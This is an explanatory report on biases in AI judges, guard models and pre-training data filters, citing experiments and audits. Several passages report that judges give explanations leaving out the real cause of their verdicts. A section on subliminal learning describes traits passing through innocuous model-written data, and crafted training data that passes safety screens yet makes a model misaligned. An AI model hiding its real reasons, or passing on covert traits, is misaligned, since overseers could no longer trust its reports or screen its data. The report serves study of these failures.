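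A judge usually receives the text it assesses in the user's message, the condition in which Tsui's models did well. The blind spot is a bigger problem when a chatbot reviews its own work in the same conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes doing the review in a fresh session for this reason, though it did not measure the blind spot directly. A fresh session is unlikely to remove all leniency, because judges in self-preference studies also received their own answers as text to mark, and many still favoured them.

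### Reasons that judges leave out

A developer might hope to find a judge's biases by reading its explanations. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether explanations mention irrelevant information that changed a verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a sentence about each text, for example that it dated from 2025 or from 1950, and then swapped the two labels. These are some of the larger shifts, and one small one:

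| Judge and task | Labels | First text chosen | After swapping the labels | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | new, old | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini, answers | new, old | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | new, old | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini, stories | new, old | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| GPT-4o, answers | expert, unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| GPT-4o, stories | human, language model | 78% | 62% | 16 |
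| Gemini, stories | human, language model | 83% | 61% | 22 |

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the shifts show. With only 100 pairs, though, the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited clarity, completeness and similar qualities. A judge can sensibly consider an answer's date, since a 1950 explanation may be out of date, but it should then give the date as a reason. The prompt may have contributed to this omission. Its format put the verdict before a brief reason, so the judges probably wrote their reasons after they had chosen.

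*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges that decide consistently but for reasons their explanations leave out. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), by contrast, judges favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, and mentioned the citations in their explanations. This may be because a citation looks like a respectable reason for a verdict.

Written reasoning that comes before an answer is a better guide to a model's biases, but still a weak one. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about people from different social groups. Some questions did not give enough information to answer, so a model that picked someone anyway might have been relying on a stereotype. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, so one accounted for less than 36% of the variation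 in the other. A Llama model judged which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes could have made the correlation look weaker than it was. The reasoning did have some influence, because all five models gave less biased answers when the prompt included unbiased reasoning.

A judge's bias is also harder to see than a fault in a text, because it is a pattern across many verdicts. When GPT-4o prefers the answer with the newer date, that answer may really be better. Only the second run, with the labels swapped, shows the date's effect. A judge reviewing a single verdict can't make that comparison, so it could report the cause only if it had some access to its own internal workings.

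### A judge with the same base model

Some evidence suggests that models have access to information about themselves that other models lack. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) cites earlier work in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data did. Other studies found that models could explain their own internal workings better than more capable models could.

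A judge built on the same base model as the system it monitors may understand that system better than a judge from another model family would, but it may also share more of the system's values and blind spots.

Garg tested part of this with models trained to have different characters, meaning different sets of values and dispositions. Judges with different characters gave different scores to identical stories. They only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family, and they were no better at recognising the character of a model that wrote a story when it came from their own family.

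In this experiment, sharing a model family with the writer gave the judge little extra bias and no extra insight. That doesn't settle the dilemma, because the earlier findings concern models that reported on themselves, while this judge saw only the stories and not the internal workings of the model that wrote them. A monitor that reads only finished text may therefore gain little from sharing a base model with the writer, and still miss factual errors that both models make. The effect of character on the scores comes from post-training, so it is not an inherited bias.

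### An automated search for unknown biases

Researchers can look for a judge's biases without trusting what it reports about itself. The method in *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, called the teacher, to propose possible biases and then tests whether they cause errors. The teacher in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-72B. The search starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and with a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. It then runs in rounds:

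1. The teacher rewrites each worse answer to appeal to a randomly chosen bias from the list, keeping the substance as similar as it can.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. Where the judge prefers the worse answer, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names biases that might lie behind them, and merges duplicates.
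5. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test, JudgeBench, to appeal to each new candidate. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

The judge's explanations serve only as a source of candidate biases. The error rate determines whether each candidate is kept, so a misleading explanation can waste effort but cannot by itself put a bias on the list. One bias found this way was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

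Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds for each of seven judges:

| Judge | Biases that passed | Original error rate | Average error rate with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

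The increase averaged 6.9 points and was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points. Lai and colleagues also checked that longer or altered answers did not account for the effect. They then used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

The counts in the table are probably too high. A candidate passes if it raises the error rate at all, and a rewrite with no real effect would do that about half the time by chance. The 6.9-point increase may also be somewhat inflated, because it was measured on the same test used to select the biases.

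More importantly, the search depends on trusted labels. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, where one answer is objectively correct. For political slant or hate speech, the researchers would need labels that people had agreed on (a later section discusses such labels). The teacher must also be able to recognise and describe the bias. Four of the seven judges were Qwen models, like the teacher, so the search could have missed faults common to the whole family.

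### Traces of bias inside the judge

Another approach is to examine a judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues gave judges the same answers with and without a cue that should not affect the score. The cues covered seven known biases. One was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another attributed the answer to GPT-2.

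The seven judges scored answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while most favourable cues had little effect. The note about unhelpful reviews lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores the most, by 1.56 points on average.

To find a bias direction, the researchers took pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score and subtracted the hidden state for the clean answer from the one for the answer with the cue. A typical difference across many pairs gives a direction *v*. They could then add or subtract that direction while the judge was working:

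*h*_new = *h* + α · *v*

Here *h* is the judge's hidden state at one layer, and α sets the size and sign of the change. A positive α made the judge score clean answers as if they carried the cue, while a negative α returned its scores for answers with the cue almost to their original level. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect, so an arbitrary change of that size does not explain the result.

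The researchers also used the directions to predict unfair scores. They trained a simple classifier on six sets of questions and tested it on three others. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning it had an 82% chance of ranking a randomly chosen fair verdict above a randomly chosen unfair one. Guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63, but it had received no training examples, so the comparison is uneven.

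The three test sets contained new questions but the same seven kinds of cue, so the score of 0.82 shows that the classifier can detect known biases on new subjects. It doesn't show whether the classifier would detect an unknown bias. A steering experiment suggests that it might detect a related one. When the researchers steered a judge with the direction for the wrong cue, the effect was less than half as strong as with the right one, but still about three to four times as strong as with a random direction.

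This method needs no labels for the correct score, because it compares a judge with itself. But it treats the score for the clean answer as fair. If the judge is already biased against an answer's content or dialect, the clean score includes that bias, and subtracting a direction for an added cue will not remove it. Researchers could build pairs for an inherited bias, such as the same hateful sentence about women and about another group, but they would have to suspect the bias first. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which developers of commercial models rarely give.

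### What self-screening can reach

A model can often identify a fault when asked about it, as GPT-2 did with many threats and insults. Self-screening can catch such faults if the model checks for the right fault in a separate step. The larger models that Schick and colleagues tested did reasonably well even when asked only about "toxic language", with no description of it. The smaller ones did no better than chance without a description, so a general question may not be enough for a very small filter.

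A model can detect some of its own faults only when they seem to be someone else's. For these, a developer can present the text in a new session without an author label, or prompt the model to reconsider. The results for real errors in Tsui's experiment suggest that this will catch a minority of the errors the model missed. For biases like the preference for recent dates, the developer can run the judge twice with the labels swapped. The judge doesn't need to detect the bias, but the developer has to guess which label to swap.

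Self-screening is least useful when the model lacks the concept of a fault or has learned the wrong standard. A missing concept is easier to fix, because a prompt can sometimes supply it. Several smaller models in the self-diagnosis study improved when the researchers described toxicity as "offensive, abusive or hateful language". A wrong standard can remain even when the prompt gives a correct definition. In the experiment by Wang and Song, Hy4 still missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups after the prompt had listed sex as a protected characteristic. A judge that has learned a wrong standard, or a health myth as fact, makes the same mistake whoever wrote the text, so a new session won't help.

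A model may fail to detect many of its inherited biases, since pre-training can give it both a tendency and the standard by which it later judges that tendency. Whether it detects a bias depends largely on whether the corpus also contains criticism of that bias. The web contains racist jokes but also many complaints about them, and a model can learn from both. A model that learned about a government mainly from that government's own media may have seen few texts that call those accounts slanted, so it could pass a slanted account even when prompted to check for slant.

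## What filters remove from training data and what they miss

One user may read a slanted article that a guard model passes, but if a corpus filter passes the article, the next model learns from it, and developers may later use that model to grade answers or filter another corpus.

### From a word list to removal

A pre-training corpus can contain billions of documents, so developers run cheap checks on all of them and costlier checks on the few that look suspicious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. It has five steps:

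1. A large model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracts key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. These terms form a word list.
2. A program searches every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus without further checks.
3. The researchers train a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled examples. Experts labelled the biology texts, and a language model labelled the general ones.
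4. The classifier reads the documents that the word list stopped and gives each a probability of being unsafe.
5. The researchers remove documents whose probability is above a threshold.

In the main stage of pre-training, the researchers didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total. In the final stage, they also trained a version with the classifier, which returned almost half of the flagged documents to the corpus. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

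The word list keeps the cost low, but it also limits what the filter can catch:

filter's recall = (share of harmful documents the list stops) × (share of those the classifier flags)

If one kind of harmful document uses euphemisms and the list flags only 30% of such documents, the filter will catch at most 30% of them, however good the classifier is.

What a filter removes also depends on the chosen threshold. The safety classifier that Minder and colleagues used rates each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). For one of their comparison models, they excluded documents rated 3 or above from learning, so the model still learned from any harmful document that the classifier rated 2.

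### A pre-trained model as the filter

A language model can also filter text without any labels. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. They then wrote trigger phrases, short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They placed each phrase after an excerpt from the start of a document and measured how likely the model found it:

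score(*d*) = the highest value of log *P*(*t*|*d*) over all phrases *t*

Here *d* is the excerpt. The model gives the phrase a higher probability after a white supremacist pamphlet than after a soup recipe, because it learned in pre-training how such pamphlets continue. The researchers first used a word list to remove slurs and explicit content. They then removed every document that scored above −4.0, which shrank the corpus by 3.7%.

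Eleven of their colleagues read a sample of the documents and labelled them:

| Label | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Discusses or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common in the first group as in the second, but most documents in the first group were harmless. The second group is much larger, so it may contain most of the harmful documents. The method would have caught about 35% of harmful documents if the first group made up 3.7% of the corpus, or about 61% if it was the highest-scoring 10%. The paper doesn't make clear which applies.

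Some of this filter's blind spots come from pre-training. It found harmful text more effectively with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that the corpus may have contained too much news. They also warn that the filter may miss kinds of harmful text that were rare in the model's own training data. Familiarity with harmful text therefore seems to help this filter, as it might help a guard model recognise a common slur.

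### Current practice

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how large language models now guide corpus filtering. Beam is an open-weight, 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection, an American company, released in November. Reflection filtered out harmful content and personal information, but describes its quality filter in more detail.

The company started with 245 billion web pages and removed duplicates. A language-model judge then scored thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4, and Reflection used these scores to find simple rules, for example about a page's length, that would remove poor text. It measured the efficiency of a rule as

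*e* = (average score of the pages kept − average score of all pages) / share of text removed

Suppose the judge gives all pages an average score of 2.0, and a rule removes 20% of the text, leaving pages with an average of 2.3 (invented numbers). The rule's efficiency is the gain in average score divided by the fraction of text removed, or 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Removing pages at random would have an efficiency of about zero. A rule is therefore efficient if it removes pages the judge scores low, so even a rule about page length can carry the judge's bias. Before adopting each leading rule, Reflection inspected the pages the rule would remove, which gave it a chance to notice such a bias.

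A strong language model then labelled several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and Reflection trained a small classifier on those labels. The rules had already cut the English web text from 47.0 to 14.9 trillion tokens, and the classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion.

The judge agreed well with the labels on a small set of pages (kappa of 0.82), but Reflection had picked pages whose quality was clear. Given one ordinary page that the judge would keep and one that it would reject, the classifier had a 95% chance of ranking the first higher. That figure measures how well the classifier copies the judge, including its mistakes. Reflection also used an older classifier's scores to choose which pages to label, taking more of those with middling or high scores, so the older classifier influenced the result.

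Reflection mainly tested whether the filtered text made training more efficient. Models trained with its classifier needed about a quarter less computing than models trained with DCLM, a widely used open classifier, to reach the same performance on general web text. This test would not reveal whether the judge and the classifier both undervalue the same dialect.

### From one filter to the next model

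Developers also reuse whole filters. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used its moderation service and other safety classifiers to remove hateful, violent and otherwise dangerous content from GPT-4o's training data. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it trained gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes models based on gpt-oss that classify content according to a written policy. A filter made for GPT-4o therefore shaped the training data of gpt-oss, which became the basis for a judge.

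Reusing a filter saves work and keeps the standard consistent, but it also repeats any mistakes the filter makes. If GPT-4o's filter missed dangerous instructions presented as fiction, both GPT-4o and gpt-oss could have learned from them. If it mistook ordinary microbiology for weapons research, both models were trained on too little microbiology, and a judge built on gpt-oss might be worse at assessing such text.

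When Fasching and Lelkes tested the moderation service, it scored hateful sentences about Christians about twice as high as the same sentences about "woke people". If the version that filtered GPT-4o's training data had similar differences in scores between groups, it would have removed more of the hate against some groups than against others.

OpenAI's reports do not measure whether gpt-oss inherited anything in this way. A full test would trace a bias from a filter into a corpus, then into a new model trained on that corpus, and finally into that model's verdicts when it is used as a filter. None of the studies discussed here does this. The RoBERTa experiment by Feng and colleagues examines how training text affects a model's verdicts, while the audits below examine how filters change the text.

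### What remains after filtering

A filter with high recall can still change the mix of harmful text in a corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 health myths written like hospital leaflets and 9,000 documents with obvious abuse. If the filter catches 20% of the myths and 97.8% of the abuse, it removes about 90% of the harmful documents, but myths go from 10% of the harmful documents before filtering to about 80% afterward.

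| | Before filtering | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health myths | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Obvious abuse | 9,000 | 8,802 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,002 | 998 |

The filter's overall recall is 90%, but the health myths grow from 10% of the harmful documents to 80%. In general,

new share = old share × (miss rate for that kind / overall miss rate)

The filter misses 80% of the myths but only about 10% of all harmful documents, so the myths' share of the remaining harmful documents grows about eightfold. The number of myths still falls from 1,000 to 800, so the filter has not made the corpus worse. But a developer who knows only the overall recall might assume that the filter removed about 90% of every kind of harmful document.

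Running the same filter again would not correct this impression, because it would pass all 998 remaining documents. Relabelling the documents it flagged, as Minder and colleagues did with their safety classifier, reveals false alarms but no misses. To find the misses, someone has to check documents the filter kept, using labels from another source.

Random checks are inefficient when harmful documents are rare. If the 998 documents are among ten million that the filter kept, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one of them. Reflection had a similar problem with scanned pages, because the transcription software occasionally repeated the same words over and over. It checked a larger share of the high-risk pages, then corrected for the uneven sampling. For example, if a developer checks one in 10 risky pages and one in 1,000 of the rest, each fault found in a risky page counts as 10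 and each fault found elsewhere counts as 1,000. Reflection used this method to estimate that its repetition detector had a recall of 92.0%.

The same method could estimate how much harmful text a filter misses, but only with a good measure of risk. If the developer uses the filter's own scores, the harmful documents it misses will score as safe, and the developer will check very few of them. Finding one more of these documents would then raise the estimate by 1,000, making it unreliable.

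### Four filters and three guard models

In June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compared corpus filters with guard models on Common Crawl sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. Two of the four filters are word lists: the list of sexual terms used for C4, and Hatebase, a list of slurs. The other two are HateBERT and the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged:

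| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of sexual terms | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

C4's list and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people much more often than sentences about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than sentences about men. The guard models come from different developers with different definitions of harm. If a corpus filter removes text about a group and a guard model then blocks text about the same group, users will see even less text about that group.

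Sentences that mention Central America had the highest rates: 99.3% for C4's list, 98.7% for Qwen3Guard and 95.9% for Llama Guard, whose rate for other regions was 26.2%. Rates this high may mean that many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as pornographic advertisements, rather than from ordinary writing about the region.

The audit calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not apply to the web as a whole. This selection can make a filter's rates differ between groups even when its rates across the full corpus are equal. Suppose that a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups and that a word list flags 200 in each. Other filters flag a further 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. Among all flagged sentences, the list's rate is 200/400 = 50% for the first group and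 200/250 = 80% for the second, although it flagged 2% of the corpus's sentences about each group.

The selection may also affect the guard models' flagging rates. Their verdicts tended to agree with C4's list (kappa of 0.25 to 0.50), so they would flag sentences about a group more often if those sentences contained more sexual terms.

The gap between men and women also appears without this selection. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) looked up people named in Common Crawl pages and measured the share of these mentions that each filter would remove. C4's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so the gap partly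 reflects what these women are known for. The study did not cover transgender people separately, so the gap for them has not been checked in this way.

### Harms that the filters missed

The June audit also ran the guard models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. The number classified as unsafe ranged from 3,921 to 10,800, depending on the guard model. About a third of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property and another third privacy, which none of the filters covers. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful depictions of people, a category that three of the four filters are meant to cover.

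Many of these flags may be false alarms. In a sample of 500 sentences, the audit's two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged and 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, explained how doctors examine a wart.

The sample favours sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure is not the filters' error rate for everything they remove from a corpus. The students' agreement rate and kappa imply that they removed roughly one sentence in six on average. They therefore seem to have kept flagged sentences at least as often as the rest of the sample, which suggests that the flags poorly predicted their decisions on these difficult cases.

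Two students cannot represent everyone's view of what is harmful, and their reasons show how unclear it is which sentences should be removed. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services. The students also saw each sentence alone, whereas many corpus filters remove whole documents. A sentence that looks offensive alone may come from a novel, or a harmless one from a hateful page.

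Different filters also miss different things. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two toxicity classifiers used to filter well-known corpora, and one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the other flagged. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters, so outsiders often cannot tell which kinds of harm a corpus is likely to contain.

### What quality filters reward

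Filters that target low quality usually remove far more text than filters that target harm, but removing low-quality text does not necessarily remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality classifiers, one to select text like Wikipedia and the other to select text like web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The first removed 15% of the sentences they tested but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. The second removed 45% but kept 69.3% of the toxic ones. Random removal would have kept 85% and 55% of the toxic sentences, respectively, so both classifiers kept toxic sentences at a slightly higher rate than other sentences. One possible reason is that much of the text they removed was clumsy but harmless, such as shopping pages.

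Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a classifier rewards. Developers train it to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier would give document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / ( *p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*) )

Here *p*_good is the document's probability in the good set, and *p*_web is its probability in ordinary web text. Suppose one document has *p*_good = 0.02 and *p*_web = 0.01, and another has *p*_good = 0.01 and *p*_web = 0.001. The first is more typical of the good set but scores 0.67, while the second scores 0.91 because it is much rarer on the web. A document's score therefore rises when it is unlike ordinary web text, as well as when it resembles the good set.

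Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training models on the highest-scoring text. With most of their good sets, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the good set itself, although they usually did better on exams. The researchers conclude that these scores mostly reflect style and subject rather than quality in a broader sense. If a community's way of writing is common on the web but rare in the good set, its documents will get low scores, however accurate or useful.

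### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how filters treat African American Language in *Data Caricatures*. This variety of English has its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit. They used a dialect classifier to search 12 mostly English corpora for documents in this variety. It classified 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

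Some of this difference comes from word lists. C4's list reduced the number of documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language from about 447,000 to about 281,000. It removed 37% of these documents but only about 8% of the whole corpus.

The researchers also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on text from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the variety of English associated with white Americans. Among texts in African American Language, the filters generally gave higher scores to transcripts of conversations than to song lyrics or social media posts. But few such transcripts are available online, so the choice of sources may affect the corpus more than the choice of filter.

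The dialect classifier's errors weaken this evidence. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read some of the C4 documents that it had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or higher. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The test of the 16 filters used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, so some filters may have been right to reject junk that the classifier had mistaken for dialect.

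Text that remains after filtering can also misrepresent the people who speak a dialect. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies that imitated the dialect in advertising. The native speakers also judged that 24.5% of the texts that remained after filtering reinforced stereotypes, although they often disagreed about which ones. A model trained on this corpus would learn the dialect partly from imitations, and a judge built on that model might inherit an inaccurate picture of how native speakers write.

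### Traits that the text does not show

A better filter could in principle find all the faults discussed so far, because they are visible in the text. Subliminal learning is harder to prevent, because a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

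A mathematical argument explains why this can happen when both models start from the same weights. Let θ be those weights, and let the teacher (the model that produces the training data) have the slightly different weights θ + Δ. For any input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the original by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of derivatives that shows how the output changes with each weight. If the student (the model that learns from the data) takes one small training step to reduce this difference, its weights change by

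step = η · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. The agreement between the student's change and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η · |*J*Δ|²

This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

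A model with two weights shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The teacher's weights are 1 and 2, and the student's weights both start at 0. Let the input (0, 1) stand for a question about owls, for which the teacher's output is 2 and the student's is 0. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is 3. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both of the student's weights by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The student's output for the owl question is now 0.3, although that question was not in its training data.

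If the student had trained on (1, 0), neither its second weight nor its answer about owls would have changed, so the argument does not guarantee that a trait will pass to the student. It also covers only small training steps and small differences between the models. It does not apply to a student built on another base model, because that student uses its weights differently.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original sentence's meaning, and the researchers removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained the original GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another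 copy on paraphrases by a model given no instructions about animals.

The first copy chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison copy when its teacher preferred dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when its teacher preferred eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference passed on even when the sentences contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points.

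The mathematical argument does not fully explain these results, because the teacher and the student had the same weights and differed only in their instructions. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning could have remained. The researchers tested only one model and only preferences for animals. They cite earlier work in which traits passed between different base models, but the text in that work still contained words associated with the trait.

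The risk of a model picking up a hidden trait from model-written text is lower in pre-training, because a new model usually starts from random weights and so does not share a base with the models that wrote parts of its corpus. The risk is greater in post-training, for instance if a developer trains a guard model on explanations written by another version of the same base model. Even an unbiased filter could miss the trait, because nothing in the text reveals it.

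A filter might do better if it examined how a text affects a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a filter that uses gradients, which measure how a training example would change a model's weights. Each had to remove 20% of the same post-training data. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three sets of mathematics problems, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% to 19.4%. The gradient filter evidently responds to something other than the subject, but these rates alone do not show that the examples it removed were harmful.

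People can also exploit the limits of screening. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that deliberately written training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Neither precaution depends on reading the text.

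## Removing harmful text before training, or keeping it

Even if a filter could find all the harmful documents in a corpus, the developer would still have to decide what to do with them. A judge trained on racist posts may absorb their assumptions, but those posts also contain the slurs, insinuations and coded phrases that the judge will later have to recognise. Removing the posts could reduce the judge's prejudice but also make it worse at detecting racist text.

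### Early evidence for keeping toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured what a model loses when toxic text is removed from its corpus. They pre-trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API and removed documents above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest scores.

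The researchers then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text, using the same labelled examples for all of them, and tested it on four sets of new examples. Separately, they measured how much toxic text the models wrote. These are the results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on the full corpus:

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Identifying toxic text | Writing toxic text |
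|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. The strictest filter lowered scores most on DynaHate, a collection of examples meant to fool classifiers, where the score in the hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

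The smaller differences may be due to chance, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for C4, and the model trained on the full corpus scores 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other on the same test. A fall of 8.6 points is less likely to be due to chance. A shortage of text is also unlikely to explain it, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved identification by 1.8%.

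Each model in this experiment learned the task from labelled examples before the test, which is close to how developers build guard models. Those examples did not make up for the text that the strictest filter had removed. Similarly, preference training narrowed but did not erase the differences between reward models built on Gemma and Llama. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to keep the model's ability to identify toxic text during pre-training, because other methods can reduce toxic writing later.

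In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued the pre-training of BERT, a small general model, on Reddit comments from communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The resulting model beat the original on all three detection datasets they tried. Some of the gain may have come from the comments' informal language rather than their hatefulness, because BERT had originally been trained on Wikipedia and books. Caselli and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on one dataset did less well on another if the two covered different kinds of abuse. Training on more hateful text therefore does not necessarily help a model detect other harms, such as false health advice.

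According to lecture slides from the ELLIS Summer School (2023), Meta excluded some sites that held a lot of personal information when it trained *Llama 2* (2023) but did no further filtering, partly so that the model would be more useful for tasks such as hate speech classification. It also wanted to avoid accidentally erasing some groups of people from the data, an error that the audits in the previous section found in several filters.

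### How toxic text can make toxicity easier to control

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason why keeping toxic text in the training data might help. A language model has to represent many more features of text than its hidden states have dimensions, so different features must share directions. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, the model may represent it in nearly the same direction as an unrelated feature. Toxicity would then be hard to detect or suppress without affecting the other feature.

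The researchers call this overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, with a length of 1, then

entanglement of *i* = the highest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

The product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so the measure is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Take three features in a plane. If their lines are 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10 degrees apart and the third is 85 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.09 and the other two 0.98. Only the third feature is then easy to change on its own.

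In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features, a group of features that was rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement. As the researchers added more examples of the group, its entanglement fell to about the average of the others.

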